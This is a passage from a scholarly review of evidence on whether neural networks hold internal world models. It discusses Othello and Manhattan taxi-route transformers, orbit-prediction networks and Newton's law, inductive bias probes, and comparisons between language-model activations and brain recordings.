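Later work has mostly confirmed that these networks represent the board, but it has also found flaws in the representation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves climbs to about 7% by the end of a game, a stricter test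 than checking only its top choice. Their probes could also tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether a move was illegal because the square was occupied, the move trapped nothing or it was out of turn, but they left causal tests of these states to later work. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes that the network's representation of the board is most fragile where two positions allow the same next moves, and a later test of the network's inductive bias showed the same weakness. Training a network to predict the next move does not directly reward it for telling such positions apart.

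### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues designed tests of coherence to expose this kind of weakness. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". One transformer learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with some noise, and a third from random walks. The turn they ranked first was nearly always one that a taxi could take.

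The tests use the fact that a taxi's possible next moves depend on where it is, not how it got there. If two routes lead to the same corner, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk network 0.50. The network should also accept some continuations after one route that it rejects after another if the routes lead to different corners. The random-walk network did this almost perfectly, and the other two did badly.

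The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to Manhattan. The networks also performed badly when forced to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

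For two years this was the standard example of a network that performs well without a coherent internal model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect at least 90% of the taxi's visits from the activations. They also changed the encoded position to another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of an initial set of 200 cases, the network's next turn was correct for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

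The network failed because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their vectors overlap. On long rides, while the taxi is still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens and another intersection's signal can become stronger. The network may then output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the coherence test. The network represented both taxis at the same, correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

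A test of coherence that uses only outputs can't distinguish an inaccurate map from an accurate map used badly. A driver with an accurate map will also take impossible turns if she loses track of where she is. The small network had good representations but reasoned unreliably with them. This supports premise 3 of the parity argument for that one network, but it shows why premise 4 needs separate support.

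The more favorable finding doesn't extend to the other networks. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network, though Vafa and colleagues' probe, scored across all positions together, had located its taxis 91% of the time. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games failed them.

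This could be a problem for language models, because people write for a purpose, just as they play to win or drive to get somewhere. But the random datasets were also much larger (20 million games versus about 140,000, and 91 million routes versus 3 million), so size may explain part of the difference. The training objective also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict several steps ahead have more similar activations for different routes to the same place.

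Beckmann and colleagues also ran a small test of simulation. They inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. For 77% of streets, it was the intersection the turn would lead to. The network can therefore usually predict where a turn leads from an intersection the taxi has not reached, although the test covered only one step.

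### Truth, places and seats in full language models

Researchers can easily test for an internal model of a board game or street map because the state is known at every moment. The evidence about full language models is weaker because ordinary text has no such known state.

Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes, which failed on negated statements, may have responded to how closely a text associates two things rather than to whether a statement is true. Such a probe would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" true. In Garg's analysis of later probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, probes trained on statements about cities and on the negations of those statements were right at least 96% of the time about negated statements on a different subject, translation. A classifier given only the wording did no better than chance. However, these results show only that the information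 can be decoded, and the probes may not separate what is true from what people widely accept.

The floor matters for places too. Wes Gurnee and Tegmark had found that probes could read the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama 2. Garg calculates how much of the available improvement over the floor a probe achieves:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For places around the world, letter combinations in the names account for 61% of the variation in location, and the probes account for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the rest. For places within New York City, letter combinations account for 33% of the variation and the probes for 22% or 36%, depending on the size of the model. Names there often contain a borough or a street number, so the probes' scores are no evidence of a map of the city.

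*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) combines decoding with intervention. The researchers gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for "above", "left" and other relations. Within a small subspace, adding the vectors for "above" and "right" gave nearly the vector for "above and to the right". The average error across the diagonals was about 6 degrees, compared with about 67 degrees in the full activations. The researchers then added the vector for one relation and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in every case for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 62% of cases for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is several words long, but that doesn't explain why "behind",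 a single word, did worst.

These results show that the model has internal states that influence which spatial word it produces. They are weaker evidence that it represents space, because both the sentences and the answers used the spatial words themselves. A stricter experiment would tell the model that the cup is above the table and the book is above the cup, reverse one of these relations inside the model, and then ask how the book is positioned relative to the table, which no sentence had stated. The study also did not include movement, so it did not test simulation.

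Vafa and colleagues tested the coherence of language models with puzzles about seating three people in a row of three seats. The clues "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" allow the same arrangements, so a model that represented the arrangements should accept the same further clues after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined every seat, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the taxi network is a reason not to treat such a score as proof that the representations themselves were at fault.

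### Pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a test of simulation from research on people. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. An advantage of 2 halves the force but doubles the length of rope one has to pull. A person can find the advantage by imagining pulling the rope and following what moves. Robertson and Wolff gave language models the computer code for drawings of pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, which was always a whole number from 1 to 5.

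The models were right 23 to 26% of the time, only slightly better than the 20% expected from guessing. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys but were mostly unaffected by irrelevant details, such as the height of the ceiling, or by stray pulleys that belonged to no system. Counting pulleys is a sensible shortcut, since systems with more of them usually have a greater mechanical advantage, but it doesn't require working out what the rope does.

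Two further experiments removed the shortcut by comparing systems with equal numbers of pulleys. When one system worked and the other was a jumble of disconnected parts, the models picked the working one 81% of the time. When the second system was connected but arranged so that pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight, they were right 51% of the time, which is chance. Apparently, the models could tell a connected system from disconnected parts but could not trace a force through it.

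The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all long superseded, so the scores are weak evidence about what current models can do. A model might also fail because it can't turn drawing code into a picture, even if it could reason about the picture once it had one. But the design is still useful because the last comparison is hard to pass by counting parts or noticing disorder. Robertson and Wolff suggest combining such tests with studying the models' internal states. If a current model passed, researchers could look for a state that encodes whether the rope supports the weight, change it from "yes" to "no", and see whether the model then predicts that pulling the rope lifts nothing.

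## Whether predicting orbits leads a network to Newton's law

Kepler could predict where Mars would be without knowing the law that made it move that way. Newton's law of gravitation explained Kepler's ellipses, and, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recounts, Newton also used it to predict tides, the orbits of comets and the motion of the moon. Keyon Vafa, who also led the study of Manhattan taxi routes, and his colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits, as Kepler did, and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025).

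### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated stars with up to ten planets each, on orbits shaped like those of known planets outside our solar system. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (one astronomical unit, or AU, is the distance from the earth to the sun). They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, using 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

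The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had stayed still.

In Newtonian mechanics, where a planet goes next depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues looked for this state by studying how the network learns something new, rather than by using an ordinary probe. A probe may find several different states in the same activations without showing which of them the network relies on. A physicist who knows Newton's mechanics can apply it to unfamiliar problems and make a lot of progress with very little data.

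### The inductive bias probe

Their method, the inductive bias probe, doesn't read activations. It has four steps:

1. The researcher picks a candidate state, such as the arrangement of discs on an Othello board.
2. She makes up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. If the answer can be 0 or 1, she assigns one of them to each state at random.
3. She fine-tunes a separate copy of the trained network on each dataset and collects its answers for other inputs.
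4. She compares the answers for pairs of inputs. A small dataset doesn't determine the right answer for a state it leaves out, so she scores the pattern of agreement and not accuracy.

Two scores describe the pattern. Let m(x) be the answer that a fine-tuned copy gives for input x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. Then, averaging over datasets and pairs of inputs,

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

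distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Suppose a counter starts on the first of two squares, and each of four inputs is a list of moves. Inputs A ("stay") and B ("right, left") both end on square 1, and inputs C ("right") and D ("stay, right") both end on square 2. There are four ways to label the squares with 0 or 1, and for each labeling the researcher gives the learner only the labels of A and C. The table shows how three imaginary learners would answer for A, B, C and D, in that order.

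| Labels of squares 1 and 2 | Tracks the square | Goes by the first move | Always repeats A's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Respecting state | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distinguishing state | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The learner that tracks the square scores only 0.5 for distinguishing state, because half of the labellings give both squares the same label. No learner that tracks the square could score higher, so Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores to make perfect performance 1. The learner that goes by the first move treats A like D and B like C, although each pair ends on different squares. The learner that always repeats A's label gets a perfect score for respecting state, but only because it never distinguishes the squares, so the method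 needs both scores.

### Othello again

Vafa and colleagues used these scores to test five kinds of network trained on Othello games. The transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict moves made the network no better at treating equivalent games alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

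Part of the reason is that two different boards can allow the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the right legal moves, which were all its earlier training had rewarded.

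The network may still represent the board despite these scores, as the interventions on Othello-GPT suggest. The task is unusual because each board gets its label at random, so knowing where the discs are helps only if the network also treats the whole arrangement as a single unit. On more natural tasks in the same study, training on moves helped a great deal. For example, the trained transformer judged whether black or white had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained one. So a network can have information about the board that it reuses for some new tasks but not others.

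### Five laws of gravity

A planet's state varies continuously, so the researchers generated 100 datasets for orbits in which the answer was a simple function of the state. They compared the network with an "oracle", a small model that received the true state as input. When the oracle gave similar answers for two orbits, the network should have done so too, but it often didn't. The network also gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

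Next they tried force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the bodies. They fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own eight planets, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

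F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

In the formula with two cosines, gravity does not depend on distance. The oracle's predictions led to the correct law in all five samples.

The result is better evidence that the network had no consistent law to apply than that it contained five laws. If predictions follow no simple law, symbolic regression still returns the formula that fits best, and that formula will vary from sample to sample.

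The oracle also had the advantage of being given the masses, whereas the network had to infer them from the motion, and the orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the force at two points on each test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies of comparable mass, which both move noticeably. Its predictions implied F ∝ m₁/eʳ, a force that at least weakens with distance, but not as the inverse square. Hidden masses are therefore unlikely to fully explain the failure to recover Newton's law.

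In an appendix, the researchers gave a similar problem to three language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, together with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt mentioned that the sun was at the origin but not that the numbers were forces. In the example that the paper prints, the number is about 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Much later the planet is at (−20.28, −15.66). Someone who suspects an inverse-square law can calculate the later number from the earlier one:

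2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.06² + 7.01²)/(20.28² + 15.66²) ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training data, so they failed mostly because they didn't recognise that it applied, as Newton had with the stone and the moon. But the experiment was small, all three models are now out of date, and it is easy to make arithmetic errors when writing out hundreds of numbers.

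### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the design of the network had kept it from learning about force. They began with the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins starts out with a random vector, so nothing tells the network that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa's group had released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors only with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Using simpler data, about a point that oscillates along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D roughly as

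1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins thus takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, but this caused another problem. A network predicting many steps ahead takes its own predictions as input, and without bins to round these off, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of dataset they tried. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse, which may be why Vafa's group had preferred bins.

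The last change was to the context length, the number of earlier positions the network receives. Newton's mechanics needs only two. If Δt is the time between positions, then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt², where a(t) = −GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The terms 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term shifts that position towards the sun. For a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2 (the values in the simulations), a planet that was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step ago and is now at (1, 0) would next be at (1.020, 0.199) if it continued in a straight line. Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three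 decimal places.

A network that receives 100 positions can work out which ellipse they lie on and continue along it without calculating any force. To find out which method their networks had learned, Liu and colleagues used linear probes for the force and for the ellipse. They described the ellipse by the lengths of its two axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation.

| Positions the network receives | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
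|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The researchers call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. As the context grew from the short length to the long one, the scores for the force fell and those for the ellipse rose.

### Why prediction did not favour Newton

The network with 100 positions could in principle have ignored all but the last two and calculated the force. A large enough network can encode either account, so universal approximation gives no reason to expect one over the other. The difference came from inductive bias. The researchers assumed that the recent past is enough to predict the near future, which is a much weaker assumption than the law of gravity, but they chose it knowing that Newton's equation needs two positions. Vafa and colleagues mention a study that supplied more, in which Pablo Lemos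 and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into it.

The Keplerian network also made better predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Anyone who trained both networks and kept the more accurate one would have discarded the one that represented forces. This is a problem for the idea that improving prediction will lead a system to the underlying law, because Kepler's account is enough if the only task is to continue an orbit.

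Newton's account is better because it also applies to motion other than orbits. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the study, suggests that training on more varied problems might therefore favour it. Chaotic motion, for instance, has no ellipse to continue, but forces still determine it. This seems plausible and resembles what happened historically, but the experiments included only orbits. The study's suggestion that a network that uses forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data is also untested.

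Liu objects to the conclusion that a network without Newton's law has no internal model, because people can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and the ellipse is a model too. He is right. If the network uses its encoding of the ellipse, the encoding represents something real about the orbit, and it would be wrong if the axes were wrong. Kepler also described orbits as ellipses without Newton's law, so dismissing the network's model as pattern completion would mean dismissing his too. The experiments therefore count against the claim that having representations is enough for scientific explanation, since both networks may represent the orbit accurately, but an ellipse doesn't explain why the planet follows it.

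The other network is "Newtonian" only in a limited sense. GM was 1 in every simulation, so the force depended on position alone, and there were no masses for the network to represent. At best, it learned the pull of one particular sun. If the sun's mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to predict the next one, because they give the planet's velocity but not how strongly its path is bending. Vafa's group did vary the masses in its tests, so passing them required more, and the later result doesn't show that a network with a short context would have passed.

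### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it tests

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, raise a different objection to the original experiment. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may damage the representations the researcher wants to find. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a single linear probe to its activations. The probe's output had a correlation above 0.90 with the inverse-square force, including on systems unlike those in training. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. The network had stopped using quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. Fine-tuning can also hide a network's failure to learn. In a simulated supernova, networks that had failed to learn to predict the explosion still gave accurate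 answers after fine-tuning.

This makes it hard to claim that the original network contained no information about force. It also weakens the argument that a poor map of the bins ruled out such information, since later layers could have computed what the bins' vectors left unclear. But Internò and colleagues answer a different question from the one Vafa's group asked. A physicist doesn't lose the concept of force after seeing a few examples of it. If a little training on forces wipes out a network's information about force, the network was not disposed to build on that information. Churchland's point that networks can represent things alike but learn differently applies here.

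Later work has found the same weakness in a similar network. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer on 100,000 orbits, a hundredth of the original number, and fine-tuned it with 25 examples of the force on each test orbit. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles, averaged 0.34. Gravity always points straight at the star, and the network's input included the star's position, so the direction was a fairly easy part of the problem. The average rose to 0.54 when the researchers gave positions relative to the star and also trained the network to predict how its own internal state for each planet would change. But they updated all of the network's weights during fine-tuning, so the objection about damage applies to their results too.

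The same study shows that a network can predict orbits more accurately while following a physical law less closely. Kepler's rule that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times means that its angular momentum stays constant. When Christou and colleagues trained the network to report angular momentum as well as positions, its average squared error in predicting positions fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, although it didn't use the reported values when predicting. This suggests that learning about a physical law can improve prediction. But when the extra training on internal states made the relative-position network's predictions more accurate, the angular momentum in those predictions drifted further from its starting value.

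### Whether a network uses the force it encodes

Liu and colleagues and Internò and colleagues rely on probes for their evidence about force, so it remains unclear whether the networks use force. High correlations can also appear without training, as Bao (2026) found in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*. In untrained versions of networks that predict videos of a pendulum, some readings correlated with the pendulum's energy at up to 0.91.

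There is a particular reason to be careful with the network that receives two positions. Rearranging the equation for the next position gives

a(t) = (r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt))/Δt²

so anyone who has the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next can find the acceleration by adding and subtracting. A linear probe can do the same. If the activations hold all three positions, the probe will find the horizontal and vertical parts of the force however the network arrived at its prediction. The high score for the strength of the force is better evidence, because the strength is not a simple sum of positions.

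Interventions on related networks have had mixed results. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, including a planet under inverse-square gravity. A probe recovered the planet's energy with an R² of 0.80. But when they replaced the encoded energy with its value from a different state, the predicted next state barely changed to match. They edited only one direction in the activations, so the network could have relied on copies of the information elsewhere. Position and velocity are also enough to determine the next state, so the network didn't need energy to predict it. Bao found that a quantity resembling energy drifted as trained pendulum networks predicted further ahead, and that holding it steady reduced their errors by about 3%. Most arbitrary corrections of the same kind made the errors much larger, though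 in one of the three networks a few of them helped more.

The network is more likely to use force than energy, because force bends the planet's path in Newton's equation. Nobody has yet tested this in the network with the short context, but the experiment would be simple. Beckmann and colleagues changed a taxi's position inside a network and watched its next turn. A researcher could likewise double the encoded force on the planet at (1, 0) and check the network's prediction of its next position. She would have to make the change before the layers that compute that position, because Liao and Cao found that editing a quantity closely tied to the output can shift the output for trivial reasons. If the network calculates with the force, the first coordinate of its prediction should fall from 0.98 to 0.94. If the coordinate stays at 0.98, the network probably doesn't use the force that the probe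 found.

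## Whether brains and language models represent things alike

Researchers could double the force that a network encodes and check how its prediction of the planet's next position changes, but nobody can do that to an astronomer's brain. Comparisons between brains and language models therefore rely mostly on recordings. These comparisons measure brain alignment, or how closely a model's activations match the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. High alignment seems to support the claim that brains and language models represent things in the same way, but how strongly depends on how researchers calculate the score and which parts of the brain they record.

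### Two methods

Most studies fit an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, describe the procedure. People read or listen to text in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, and the researchers run the same text through the language model. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they find the weights w that best predict its activity from the activations x:

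predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

They then apply these weights to text they had held back. The score is the correlation between the predicted activity and the recorded activity.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy and a person's brain responds a little differently each time it hears the same story. Researchers estimate the highest achievable correlation, the noise ceiling, from repeated recordings. *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes*, for example, uses responses to five repetitions of one story. Suppose the ceiling for a voxel is 0.40 and a language model scores 0.30. Its normalised score is

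0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The model accounts for 0.75², or about 56%, of the variance that any model could predict. A model that "explains 100%" of this voxel would still have a raw correlation of only 0.40.

The other standard method, representational similarity analysis, compares patterns of similarity. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses it to compare language models with one another, and it works the same way with brains. For example, a researcher might use three sentences: (A) "The dog chased the cat", (B) "The puppy ran after the kitten" and (C) "Interest rates rose". The researcher measures how far apart each pair is in the model's activations and in the brain's responses, then compares the two sets of distances.

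| Pair | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.9 |

None of the distances match, but both systems put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. This method needs no fitted weights. It tests for a structural correspondence between brain and model, not between either of them and the world.

### Evidence that they are alike

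*The neural architecture of language* (2021) made such comparisons prominent. In it, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, reached the noise ceiling on one of them, and models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. Even untrained transformers did surprisingly well. They concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that a model's architecture contributes substantially to how well it predicts brain activity.

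Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, argue that brains and language models share a format, the population code. In a population code, a pattern of activity across many units, rather than any single unit, represents a word or a rule, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Recordings from human language areas fit this description, because single neurons there respond to mixtures of linguistic features and are sensitive to context. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers used electrodes to record people's brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Activations from Whisper, a speech-to-text network, predicted this activity far better than categories such as phonemes and parts of speech did. Whisper's early acoustic activations predicted activity at a fairly small set of sensory and motor sites,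 while its later, word-level activations best predicted activity in higher language areas.

Nastase and colleagues say that a good linear fit does not by itself show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm, and they defend only the narrower claim about format. That claim is plausible but easy to satisfy. Population codes are, by their account, found nearly everywhere in brains, including in vision and movement, so two systems can share this format and represent quite different things.

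A correlation also doesn't show whether the resemblance affects the model. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this by making models less like brains. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models on a Harry Potter chapter or a set of radio stories, using brain images from people reading the same text. The training rewarded a model for predicting words but penalised it if its activations could predict the readers' brain activity. A control model had the same training with the brain images in scrambled order, so they no longer matched the text.

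The two kinds of model were about equally good at predicting words. But on a benchmark of more than 200 datasets, covering grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning, the less brain-like models did significantly worse overall. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it fell just short of significance with the Harry Potter chapter, and the results were inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had weakened brain alignment less.

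This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed brain alignment and observed an effect. However, the benchmark consists of probes, so the less brain-like models lost linguistic information that a simple classifier could read. That loss is expected if brain activity in language areas reflects grammar and meaning, since removing whatever predicts the activity would also remove some information about them. The result therefore suggests that brain alignment depends partly on real linguistic information. It doesn't show that a model has to resemble a brain to use language, because the altered models predicted words as well as the controls did.

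Sourati and colleagues looked for a more specific match. Different brain systems specialise in different things, so they used prompt instructions or fine-tuning to make six "expert" versions of a language model, for sensory, spatial, numerical, social, abstract and reasoning content. For each matching brain system, they ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted activity inside the system than outside it. By chance, the matching expert would have an average rank of 3.5. When they gave instructions to a Llama model and used brain recordings of people listening to stories, the matching expert came first or second in every system. The matching experts' average rank was better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the result was statistically significant in 12. Making the model an expert in something irrelevant, such as restoring vintage typewriters,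 had no comparable effect.

Most of these brain systems lie outside the areas specialised for language, so the study extends the similarity beyond language processing. But the participants only followed stories or read short passages while being scanned. The "reasoning" expert may have predicted activity in the brain's reasoning system because both respond to passages about reasons and inferences. That similarity in how they respond to text would not show whether they solve problems in similar ways.

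### Shuffled sentences and simple confounds

Schrimpf's original results have held up poorly. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three sets of recordings and found a flaw in how the earlier study had split them into training and test data. In one set, people read short passages a sentence at a time. Schrimpf and colleagues had split the sentences at random, so the third sentence of a passage might be in the training data and the fourth in the test data. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the responses to neighbouring sentences are similar. A model can therefore score well just by treating neighbouring sentences alike.

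Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language. It gives similar vectors to sentences that are close together in a passage and unrelated vectors to sentences from different passages. When they divided the data at random into training and test sets, this model predicted brain activity as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three sets of recordings. When they held out whole passages instead, its score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed well above zero. Under this stricter test, among models that took context into account, those that were better at predicting words no longer predicted brain activity better.

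Simple properties of the text explained most of what remained. Hadidi and colleagues combined a word's or sentence's position in the text, the rate at which words arrived and, for one dataset, GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. Together these accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained, which removes the reason for thinking that an untrained transformer resembles a brain. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), which used transformers trained on proteins as a control, also found that positional information was key to the scores.

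These simple predictors are confounds in different senses. GloVe vectors capture some of what words mean, so their success shows that much of the fit doesn't need context, but the fit may still depend on meaning. Position may also partly reflect meaning. Hadidi and colleagues point out that in one dataset the activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning.

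The criticism also applies to few studies of other datasets. Of the 28 that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only one had divided its data at random. Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of the paper in *Open reviews* (2025) and agreed that the method was wrong, but warned against dismissing the whole field because of it. He noted that another group had found the link between word prediction and brain prediction in about a hundred people, using fMRI and magnetic recordings. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed but leaning towards such a link.

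Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much higher standard. To count as aligned, a model has to pass four tests:

1. Its activations predict brain activity better than a set of controls do, such as random features or the model's own activations shifted in time.
2. Its pattern of matches across the brain resembles the pattern one gets by comparing brain recordings with each other.
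3. Removing a particular mechanism from the model's activations selectively harms predictions of the matching brain responses.
4. Its score comes reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

Jia applied these tests to existing recordings of people listening to speech. None of the 146 combined results passed, because in every case a control explained the apparent match. To check that the tests could be passed, Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and the tests detected it.

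The audit is a useful correction to studies that report only a prediction score, but it is weak evidence that brains and models represent things differently. Only 35 of its 414 predictive comparisons gave a positive correlation before Jia applied any controls, so most had little apparent success for a control to explain away. In one of the main datasets, recordings from one person's brain failed the second test when Jia compared them with another person's, so a language model's failure on those recordings means little. Jia says the result is not a general verdict on language models.

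### What a high score leaves open

Even if a model passed every control, it would still be unclear whether the brain and the model work in the same way. In *Lost in Translation*, Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) argue in Marr's terms that two systems can have similar intermediate representations but use different algorithms to transform them. The activations of transformers that read from left to right, transformers that fill in gaps and older networks that read one word at a time all correlate with brain activity, and researchers don't agree on which correlate best. These networks process a sentence in quite different ways, so at most one of them could closely match the way the brain does it.

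The flexibility of the fitted weights makes this worse. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements, so that they knew the right answer, and tested whether the fitting procedure could identify the model that had produced them. The best-fitting model was not always the right one. If the procedure can pick the wrong model when the right one is among the candidates, it is even less reliable for brains, where probably none of the candidates is right.

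A high score also does not show whether the language model or the brain uses the information, which functional accounts require for representation. The researcher fits the weights in an encoding model, and these weights, like a probe's, may rely on a small part of the activations that has no effect on the language model's choice of next word. A voxel's activity may likewise vary with a feature of the text without any other part of the brain using that variation.

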